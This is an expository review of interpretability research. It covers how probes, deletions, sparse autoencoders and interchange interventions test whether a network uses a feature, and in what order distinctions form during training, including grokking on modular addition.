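A probe could find the start of a phrase quite reliably, yet deleting this information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words by less than one percentage point, from 57.7%. Deleting the part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, which is good evidence that the prediction depends on it. Elazar and colleagues conclude the same about grammatical relations, but there deleting random directions had already destroyed almost all of BERT's accuracy, so the evidence is much weaker. Their method also deletes only what a linear probe can read, and it tests only the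 steps after the deletion, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite both experiments for the principle that researchers should separate information a network represents from information it uses. They add that showing a part matters does not show what it does. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, which can make the region seem more important to the song than it is. In language models, an important part can seem unimportant when deleted, because later components can partly make up for its loss.

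Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a part supposedly performs and predicting from it what should change and what should stay the same. Suppose a network outputs both whether a mushroom is poisonous and what colour it is. If one unit encodes smell, and smell indicates poison, then switching that unit on for an odourless mushroom should change the poison output but not the colour output.

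### Used but hard to see

A network can also depend on a feature that standard methods barely detect. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two independent properties of a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to report both without error on new strings.

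They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained, by fitting a linear regression that predicts each unit's activity from the property's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these results, reports that the easy property explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. This gap need not affect accuracy. If one property shifts the activity by 10 units along one direction and another shifts it by 3 units along a second direction, their variances are in the ratio 100 to 9, but without noise a readout can still distinguish the values of each property perfectly.

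Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the network used both properties. For each property, they calculated the average difference in the network's activity between strings with and without it, then added a multiple of that difference to the activity or subtracted it. They could reverse the network's answer about that property for every test string without changing any answer about the other. The hard property needed a smaller change because it accounted for less of the variance in activity.

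Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy property first, and its share of the variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training a network on the hard property alone before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other cause is that a nonlinear property can have several encodings that are not equivalent. For the mushrooms that are poisonous when they have a smell or spots but not both, a network could compute "at least one of the two" and "both", then subtract the second from the first. Or it could compute "smell without spots" and "spots without smell", then add them. The first code treats the two kinds of poisonous mushroom alike but separates the two kinds of harmless mushroom, and the second code does the reverse. Both have no merging errors and 0.5 bits of excess, but neither can be computed from the other, because each loses a distinction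 that the other keeps. When a network mixes such encodings, the activity that serves the hard property spreads over many directions, and a regression on the property's value finds only some of it. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the relevant digits and also trained the hard property first.

Easy properties do not always take up the most variance. In one image task, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour although they learned colour first, and some combinations of training method and regularisation slightly favoured the hard property at the end of training. Common properties also took up more variance than rare ones of equal difficulty. A feature's share of the variance therefore reflects several things besides how much the output depends on it.

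This matters because many methods treat variance as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, replaces activity with the few directions along which it varies most. In the first two components, the network's activity formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, with no visible trace of the hard one. With only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy property, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four components were kept.

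Representational similarity analysis, which compares networks by their tables of similarities, was just as misleading. A network that computed both properties looked very much like one that computed only the easy property and very unlike one that computed only the hard property. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could look less like each other than like networks trained on easy ones. Braun and colleagues had already used their elephant to show that, in theory, a network's similarities need not reflect its function, but here the mismatch arose from ordinary training.

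Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example to show that a system can use a feature without that feature being easy to read. This kind of encryption allows calculation on encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to what the same step would have given on the original data. A system could therefore use a feature at every step while its activity looked like noise to anyone without the key. Such calculation is generally too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks are unlikely to resemble it closely.

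Interventions do not fully settle whether a network uses a feature, because researchers usually intervene on features that a probe, a regression or a principal component analysis has already found. A large change along one direction may also overwhelm other contributions, making one mechanism among several look like the only one.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property that a researcher chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to discover features without such a choice. As Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it turns a layer's activity h into a long list of coefficients z, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

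z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ keeps the coefficients from being negative and helps to make most of them zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers treat as a feature, and its coefficient gives the strength of that feature for the input. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z)

where the penalty is typically the sum of the coefficients. (Some versions simply keep the largest few, and a crosscoder shares one dictionary between several layers, models or checkpoints.) The network's own loss does not appear in this formula. A feature earns its place by helping to describe the activity briefly, whether or not later layers use it. Because the first term is a squared error, it favours features with high variance, so Lampinen and colleagues warn that the method may neglect properties like their hard one.

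The penalty can also favour the wrong units. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a hypothetical network that encodes coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A sparse autoencoder with enough room might learn nine features, one for each combination. Suppose every feature direction has length 1, and the colour directions are at right angles to the shape directions. To describe a red circle, the six-feature dictionary needs two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2, while the nine-feature dictionary needs one coefficient of √2, about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, so the penalty is lower for the nine-feature dictionary. With a large enough dictionary, every data point could have its own feature.

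Splitting occurs when one general feature becomes several narrower ones. In a related fault, absorption, a general feature is inactive wherever a more specific one is active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) models absorption as a dictionary in which the specific feature carries both its own contribution and the general feature's. For example, a sparse autoencoder might have a feature that looks like "smelly" but is inactive for smelly mushrooms with spots, because a separate feature covers those. This is the earlier "smell without spots" feature, which on its own makes merging errors even if the network represents smell perfectly, because the fault is in the autoencoder's description. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced absorption and overlap between features in Google's Gemma-2-2B and in a larger model.

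If the features belong to the network, every training run of the autoencoder should find them. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders, differing only in their random starting weights, on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

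Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Different runs seem to have produced different axes for that region, much as a map can have axes at any angle. Any of those axes would look like a discovery to a researcher who had trained only one autoencoder.

A feature can also be easy for people to name without being one that the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders yielded plausible explanations even for a language model with random weights. Random weights still turn different words into different activity, so structure in the text survives. In the experiment on strings, a linear probe could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

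### Where sparse features predict interventions

Even so, the stable features help GPT-2 predict the next token. Gerasimov and colleagues rebuilt the model's activity with some features missing and measured how much worse it predicted. Removing stable features worsened its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable features are active less often. Automatic explanations mentioned fragments of words more often for unstable features (38.9%) than for stable ones (11.3%).

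Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested effects more directly in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five sparse autoencoders from different random starts and paired each feature with the one in another run whose direction matched best. Li then removed the two features separately from the encoder's activity and recorded how each removal changed the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners.

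Similar directions are not enough. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active on the same input. To predict which pairs would pass, Li compared what the two features add to the layer:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their coefficients agree across patches of the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li predicted a pass when the error was 0.25 or less, and was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting on the first set of test images. If two features are equally strong and always active together, but their directions have a cosine of only 0.7, the formula gives an error of 0.6, so they should fail. Gerasimov and colleagues would count them as the same feature, so their 75% probably overestimates how often a feature with the same effect returns.

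Many sparse features, though far from all, let researchers predict what an intervention will do. This is good evidence against the idea that they are accidents of one training run. It does not prove that they are the units the network computes with, because two autoencoders could find the same nine features in a network that uses six.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers use "feature" in different senses, though asking for a network's own units assumes it has only one. Some mean a step in the network's computation, like a variable in a program. Others mean a property of the input that the network's activity encodes and that one can manipulate to change the output in a sensible way. Theoretical work often assumes a list of features from the start. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two conditions for a part of a network to represent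 a concept. The first, and the only one a probe can help test, is that the part must be active for instances of the concept. The second is that removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction.

More than one description may satisfy both conditions. Suppose a network has to sort mushrooms into four kinds: smelly and red, smelly and white, odourless and red, and odourless and white. One layer encodes smell along one direction and colour along another, so the four kinds sit at the corners of a square. A researcher could describe this layer with two features, smell and colour, or with four, one for each kind. Both descriptions divide the mushrooms into the same four groups and predict the network's answer for every mushroom. A researcher could even describe the layer by listing every input separately.

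The coarser descriptions save work, because if the network treats all smelly red mushrooms alike, a tester can check that class once instead of every photograph. Whether we describe the mushrooms by smell and colour or as four kinds matters when something new turns up. If the training data contained no smelly white mushrooms, the description by smell and colour would still predict that one should fall at the empty corner of the square, while a list of the three familiar kinds would give no prediction. Researchers can test that prediction, so the dispute is partly empirical.

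*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats the weak claim that networks encode some or many features as directions as well supported, and the strong claim that they encode all or nearly all features this way as speculative. It adds that a feature need not correspond to anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. Some knowledge may have no corresponding feature. For example, a network could move a chess knight correctly through many small dispositions, without encoding the rule anywhere.

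The essay also describes features in small language models that, in a particular circuit, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. Narrower meanings were suggested by the examples that activated these features most strongly. A researcher who named the features from those examples, as is common, would have missed what they did in that circuit.

To judge whether a network matches its task, we need to know whether its output depends on how it groups the inputs. The two-feature and four-feature descriptions group them in the same way, so that part of the dispute does not affect the answer.

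### Swapping activity within and across cells

An interchange intervention, defined in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), can test whether a network uses a feature. Researchers run the network on a base input but replace part of its activity with what a different input, the source, produces there. If the replaced part codes the task cell, the answer should change to the source's when the two inputs belong to different cells and stay the same when they belong to the same cell.

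In one example, a layer has three units, which code "smell and spots", "smell without spots" and "red". The network classifies a mushroom as poisonous if either of the first two units is active, and all eight kinds of mushroom are equally common. The table shows the share of swaps that had the predicted result.

| Activity swapped | Same cell: answer stays | Different cells: answer switches |
|---|---|---|
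| "Red" | 100% | 0% |
| "Smell and spots" | 87.5% | 50% |
| Both smell units | 100% | 100% |
| Whole layer | 100% | 100% |

The "red" unit passes every same-cell swap only because the output ignores it, so passing these swaps doesn't by itself show that the network uses a unit. The "smell and spots" unit fails some swaps of both kinds. For example, when its value of zero for a smelly mushroom without spots is copied to a smelly mushroom with spots, the network classifies the second mushroom as harmless, although both are poisonous. Swapping the two smell units together fixes this, which shows that they are two halves of a split feature.

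The last row should be read with caution. Replacing the whole layer makes the later layers process the source input, so the swap succeeds in any network that answers correctly. Researchers should therefore also swap everything except the candidate part. If the candidate carries all the information about the cell that the network uses, these reverse swaps should never change the answer. They would also detect weak or scattered features that no one had identified, which partly addresses Lampinen and colleagues' worry about completeness. In a transformer, the swap has to cover every position from which later layers could recover the same information.

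One failed swap refutes an exact match, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) shows with a worked counterexample. Successful swaps are less conclusive. *PLOT* (2026) scores a proposed match by the share of swaps that give the predicted output, and cautions that a high score supports the match only for the pairs tested. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that in practice one may be able to check a match only on states that arise from the network itself. Partial swaps can also create combinations that no input produces, such as both smell units active at once, and a network's response to those may reveal little about how it normally works.

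To make a convincing case for a match, researchers would start with a task whose partition they already know. They would use probes to check whether the layer separates all the cells and what else it keeps, and swaps within and across cells to find which part the output depends on. The same procedure should fail on random directions and on untrained networks. They would also have to compare the full label probabilities if the task uses log loss, and whole continuations if it is a sequence task. Beckmann and colleagues made a swap across cells in their taxi experiment, where inserting another intersection's code usually produced a turn that was correct from that intersection. A same-cell swap would insert the code from a different route to the same intersection, with the same destination, and check that every later turn keeps its probability.

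## In what order do distinctions form during training?

Swaps and deletions can show which distinctions a trained network uses. The network learned these distinctions at different times, and for some very simple networks a formula gives the time at which each one forms. That time depends mostly on how much of the data the distinction helps to predict.

### Broad distinctions and fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies the kind of two-layer linear network that Braun and colleagues later used, ŷ = W₂W₁x. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. Training starts from small random weights.

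The table of correlations between items and properties contains what the network can learn. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its strength s measures how much of the table it accounts for. Suppose canaries and salmon share four properties, such as being able to move, while oaks and roses share four others, such as having roots. Each item also has one property of its own. Two modes then have a strength of 3. One describes the average of all four items, and the other separates animals from plants. Two more modes have a strength of 1. One separates canaries from salmon, and the other separates oaks from roses.

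Let a be the size that a mode has reached in the network's own input-output map. It is the product of one weight in each layer, and the gradient on each of these weights is proportional to the other weight. As a result, a follows

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that shrinks as the learning rate grows. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. Growth stops when a reaches s, because there is no error left to correct. The full solution, starting from a₀, is an S-shaped curve:

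a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

It reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.01, the distinction between animals and plants reaches half strength at about 0.95τ, and the distinction between canaries and salmon at about 2.3τ. The distances between items in the hidden layer change accordingly:

| Time | Broad modes learned | Fine modes learned | Distance from canary to salmon | Distance from canary to oak |
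|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1.5τ | 96% | 17% | 0.58 | 1.75 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 1.41 | 2.00 |

The items first form an animal group and a plant group, and each group divides later. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network produced the same order, with animals separating from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Saxe and colleagues derived this order for a class of data in which properties pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate. In such data, broader distinctions always have stronger modes. Psychologists have long argued that infants' concepts divide in the same order.

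The network in this example never makes a merging error by the strict measure H(T|Z), because canaries and salmon produce slightly different activity even in its random starting code. The distinction "forms" in the sense that it grows large enough to affect the output.

Between the two stages, the network makes mistakes that aren't in any of its training examples. Its prediction that salmon can fly rises from nearly 0 to about 0.4 at 1.5τ, then falls back to 0. Until it learns how the two animals differ, it gives both roughly the average properties of an animal. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who believe that worms have bones.

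### What the order depends on

The derivation assumes linear units, small starting weights, a low learning rate and inputs that are uncorrelated with each other. It also requires a hidden layer. In a network with a single layer of weights, every mode reaches half its final strength at about 0.69τ, however strong it is. The order arises because the network multiplies two weights that both start small, which delays weak modes more than strong ones.

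Strong modes usually correspond to broad distinctions, but not always. For example, in a set of two pairs of items, each item might have a similarity of 1 to itself, b to its partner and 0 to the items in the other pair. The squared strengths of the modes are then proportional to 1 + b for the distinction between the pairs and 1 − b for the distinctions within them. If partners tend to have opposite properties, b is negative, so the distinctions within pairs are stronger and form first. Saxe and colleagues find the same for deeper hierarchies, and suggest that this could help to explain why people learn names such as "bird" faster than "animal" or "robin".

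Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues calculate this for a category of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f properties, buried in noise among Nₒ items and N_f properties:

C = [ (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

Here p is the chance that a member has one of the category's properties, and q is the background chance of a property. The network learns the category only if C is greater than 1. If members always have the properties and the background chance is one half, the first factor of C is 1. Then, among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, C is about 1.3 for a category of 40 items that share 40 properties and about 0.7 for one of 30 items that share 30, so the network can learn only the larger category.

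Large starting weights can remove the order altogether and even prevent new features from forming. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, demonstrate a closely related effect with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate a smaller one. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden units' weights grew and turned towards the directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved, because tiny changes were enough to correct the output. Researchers call the first regime rich and the second lazy. In the lazy regime, the hidden layer keeps roughly the distinctions it started with, and training changes how the output combines them.

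### From saddle to saddle

When the modes differ enough in strength, the loss falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. During a plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why networks have so many saddles. Suppose we train a network with one hidden unit until it stops improving, then add a second unit whose weights are all zero. The first unit still has zero gradient. The second does too, because the gradient on its incoming weights is multiplied by its outgoing weight and vice versa, and both are zero. The larger network therefore stays at the smaller one's solution until a small disturbance lets the second unit grow. The paper also proves that two units with equal weights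 get equal gradients and remain equal, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time.

Zhang and colleagues call a solution simple if it needs few units, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. They observed that small linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks, among others, each paused at a solution that one unit could express, then moved to one that needed two.

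The factor that determines which solution comes next varies by network. In linear networks, it is the data. If the starting weights have size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂, the second mode is around ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) in size when the first becomes large. For ε = 0.01 and strengths of 3 and 1, that is about 0.05, so the stages are clearly separate. If the strengths are 3 and 2.7, it is about 0.63, and the two modes grow almost together.

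In networks whose units square their input, the starting weights matter more. The growth rate of a unit of size m is roughly proportional to m² rather than m. Suppose two otherwise identical units start at 0.02 and 0.01. By the time the first has grown large, the second has only reached 0.02. With ordinary exponential growth, the second would stay half the size of the first while both were small, so a twofold head start would matter much less.

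*Alternating Gradient Flows*, a 2025 paper by Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, turns this picture into a procedure for predicting what a two-layer network learns and when. It divides the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, which are still too small to affect it. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that maximises its utility, which is the average match between its output and the error left by the active neurons. The first dormant neuron to grow large enough becomes active. All the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new error for the remaining dormant neurons to match.

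Kunin and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly describes the course of training for one very simple kind of linear network, as the starting weights shrink towards zero. In other cases they rely on partial derivations and simulations. They note that real loss curves do not always have visible steps, though a smooth curve might consist of many small steps.

Most results for deep networks concern the start of training. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that along the best route away from the first saddle, one direction dominates the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, its singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so at least twice as large in layer 16. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the rest of training in deep networks as an open problem. Simon and colleagues treat it as a consistent finding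 that solvable linear models learn some components of a task before others, and they list small starting weights, greater depth, noisier training steps and weight penalties as conditions that strengthen this tendency. For networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, they see many separate results but no unified framework.

A solution that needs few units can still make fine distinctions. For example, a single unit whose activity is proportional to a mushroom's weight takes a different value for almost every mushroom. Saddle-to-saddle learning therefore supports the coarse-to-fine account only where, as in the evolutionary tree, the directions that reduce the loss most also divide the inputs into large groups.

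### Addition on a clock

Researchers know the task partition for modular addition, a nonlinear task, and know in some detail what networks learn from it. The network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, this is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The task partition groups the 12,769 pairs of numbers by answer into 113 cells of 113 pairs each. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others until about 10,000 epochs, when its accuracy on them rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

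The finished network had learned to add by rotation. It converts each number into waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is the frequency. It then combines them using the rule

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar rule for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score made up of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), each of which is largest when c is the right answer. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

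The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong one, which scores 0.998. If the network adds all five waves with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because no wrong answer is near the peak of every wave. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies together lowered the loss by 70%.

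The parts of a wave also match the task better together than alone. Consider the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2), which have the same sum, at frequency 14:

| Pair | cos(wa)cos(wb) | sin(wa)sin(wb) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −0.49 | 0.51 | −1.00 |
| (2, 2) | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Each product tells the two pairs apart, which is an excess distinction, because products depend on a − b as well as on a + b. The subtraction cancels the part that depends on a − b. (The cosine of the sum is not enough by itself either. It merges every sum n with 113 − n, and only the sine separates them.)

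Most hidden neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network computed mixtures of such products at a single frequency. When the researchers kept only the part of each neuron's activity that depended on a + b, the loss fell by 77%. So the hidden layer contained distinctions the task didn't require, and removing them improved the output.

### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues tracked two measures over training to find out when the rotation method formed. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the waves in a + b at the five final frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed.

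For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies did not affect how well it did on them. From then until epoch 9,400, its ordinary loss hardly changed on training or new pairs, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually coming to depend on the rotation method for pairs it had already memorised. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

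This is the opposite of the coarse-to-fine order. A network that memorises has to distinguish individual pairs, even those with the same sum, and it learns to treat pairs with the same sum alike only later. Kleinman and colleagues' odd/even classifier likewise gained class information that it later lost. The usual order fails here because the network is trained on so few of the pairs that memorising them reduces the loss faster than generalising. Nanda and colleagues found no delay between learning the training pairs and generalising when there were enough training pairs. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised.

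One has to know the final frequencies to calculate the two measures. Nanda and colleagues say that they could not have used the measures to predict when the jump would come.

Other work finds the structure even in networks that never generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines simpler ReLU networks, whose input weights form nearly square waves. In a finished network, the offset of each unit's output wave equals the sum of the offsets of its two input waves. This relation largely held even in networks trained on labels so noisy that accuracy reached only 0.40%. When the researchers built ideal waves using the offsets from these networks, the resulting models reached 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. This goes a little far, because the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves, and the noisy networks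 could not use the offsets to add.

### Why these frequencies?

The task does not favour 14 or 35 over the other frequencies. Because 113 is prime, renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other, so no frequency is meaningfully lower than another. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent does not necessarily find waves just because they can solve the task, and looks for the explanation in statistics of the training data.

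Kunin and colleagues studied the order of learning for inputs that favour some frequencies. They used p = 20 and represented each number by a shifted copy of one pattern, made from three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 hidden neurons learned the waves one at a time, largest first. In the theory, the minimum wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its size, so halving the size makes the minimum wait eight times as long.

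Nanda and colleagues, however, gave every number its own input unit, and in that code all frequencies are equally large. The starting weights therefore determine which frequencies the network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition between frequencies inside each neuron of a two-layer network. Every frequency is present in the neuron's random starting weights, and the one that comes to dominate starts out large, with its input and output waves well aligned. It does so for the same reason that a unit starting at 0.02 outgrows one starting at 0.01. Weight decay later removes the other frequencies.

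Two networks can therefore learn the same 113 cells using different frequencies, and they can even combine the waves differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms that transformers use to solve modular addition, known as the Clock and the Pizza. The task determines which pairs belong together, but the features a network uses to group them depend partly on its random starting weights.

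### Single words before longer contexts

Researchers can compare a language model's predictions at different checkpoints with those of n-gram models, which predict a token from only the last n − 1 tokens. A unigram model (n = 1) ignores the history and predicts tokens by their overall frequency, so it puts all histories in one cell. A bigram model groups histories by their last token and a trigram model by their last two, so each grouping divides the cells of the one before.

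Language models approach these groupings in order of context length, shortest first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports an experiment by Chang and colleagues, who trained a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from five random starts. The models' predictions first came to resemble unigram frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then the probabilities of successively longer n-grams, up to at least n = 5.

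*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes a different test, on the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The researchers generated random text that matched the training data only in its token or token-pair frequencies, and measured each checkpoint's loss on it. This loss is harder to interpret later in training. By step 1,000, the largest model had begun to predict random tokens better as it read more of them, and this improvement was larger after step 8,000. Its loss therefore reflected both the frequencies it had learned in training and what it picked up from the random text itself.

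A good match with bigram probabilities can also come mostly from unigrams. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) separates the two using

log p(token | previous token) = log p(token) + PMI

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is what the previous token adds. For example, if "mushroom" makes up one word in 10,000 but one in 100 after "poisonous", its log probability rises from −13.3 to −6.6 bits, and the PMI is 6.6 bits. In both models that the paper examined, linear probes could read unigram log probability best. They read PMI much less well than the bigram probabilities that include it, so a high score for bigrams is not good evidence that a model has encoded how the two tokens are related.

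Grouping histories by their last few words removes merging errors but creates distinctions of little use, so the n-gram order is also not a steady progression towards the task partition. For example, a bigram model puts histories ending in "mushrooms" and "fungi" in different cells, although their continuations may be almost the same. The comparison uses the models' outputs, so it shows the order in which context comes to affect predictions, which may differ from the order in which features appear inside the network.

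### Distinctions that never arrive

An early distinction can prevent a later one from forming. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, even when the photograph changed greatly. Larger networks and several other training methods gave the same result.

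Kunin and colleagues' definition of utility suggests why a network that has learned the digit may not learn to use the photograph. A dormant neuron grows only if its output matches an error that the active neurons have left. Once the digit predicts every label, hardly any error remains for a neuron that could tell cars from trucks. As with colour and shape in Hermann and Lampinen's images, this is not a merging error, but what the network learned first determines what it does when the digit and photograph conflict. The 2026 paper does report that networks can attend to the photograph when one takes the leading singular directions of their weights as the most important features.

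If the easy cue is imperfect, it leaves some error, and the amount of data then affects whether a network learns a harder cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that states a rule and then uses it to describe the labels. A complicated rule takes more bits to state, so it shortens the message only if it saves more bits than that on the labels. Hermann and Lampinen's easy and hard cues were 80% and 90% accurate, so describing a label takes 0.72 bits with the easy cue and 0.47 with the hard one. If the hard rule took 100 bits more to state, it would shorten the message only after about 400 examples. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had 256 examples, enough to save only about 65 bits, and they relied more on the easy cue.

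The 100 bits are only an illustration, and nobody knows how many bits a rule actually takes for a given network. But Marty and colleagues found, on a partly artificial benchmark, that networks changed features in the order their theory predicts as the amount of data grew. They compared networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas the order Saxe and colleagues describe occurs within a single training run. "Simple" also has a different meaning in each case. It means a short description for Marty, few units for Zhang, and a short context in the n-gram comparisons. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that such meanings are not equivalent, so evidence that networks learn simple things first in one sense does not show that they do so in the others.

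## How can interpretability methods follow a feature through training?

Nanda and colleagues could watch the rotation method form because they already knew which five frequencies to look for. Nobody has a similar list of features for a language model, so researchers have to discover them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then recognise the same features at other checkpoints.

Following a feature through training is hard because each autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily. Feature 17 might respond to plural nouns in an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint and to commas in an autoencoder trained on the next. One solution is to match features by what they respond to. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, compared small language models before and after further training on new kinds of text. They counted a feature as persisting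 if its activity correlated above 0.8 with that of some feature in the later model. After a model had trained on Lua, another programming language, the best match for a feature for Python exception handling had a correlation of only 0.41, so they concluded that the feature had disappeared.

When a feature has no match in a second autoencoder, the network may have lost the feature, or the second autoencoder may have divided up the same activity differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a feature was missing from another autoencoder about a quarter of the time, even when both described the same layer of the same finished model. If a quarter of matches failed independently at each comparison, only 18% of features would still be matched after six comparisons, even in a network that never changed.

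### Probing for one property

Four other methods avoid this matching. The simplest is to choose a property in advance and train a new probe for it at every checkpoint. The researcher's labels define the property, so it stays the same throughout training.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed grammatical number through the training of Pythia-6.9B. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. At each of 32 checkpoints, they trained a linear probe to tell from the last hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural. The probe was nearly perfect by step 512 of 143,000, while probes given only the prompt's words, or random numbers, stayed near chance. The researchers also probed the untrained network as a control.

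At step 512, the model still chose between the two verb forms no better than chance. The probe therefore shows when the information becomes easy to read, which can be before the output starts to depend on it. The probe also misses any excess distinction that nobody has labelled.

### Starting each autoencoder from the previous one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, introduced SAE-Track, a method that needs no labels. They train an autoencoder from random weights on the first checkpoint, then train a copy of it on the second checkpoint, a copy of that one on the third, and so on. Each feature starts a round where it ended the last, so it usually keeps the same number from one autoencoder to the next. The later autoencoders also need less than a twentieth as many training steps as the first.

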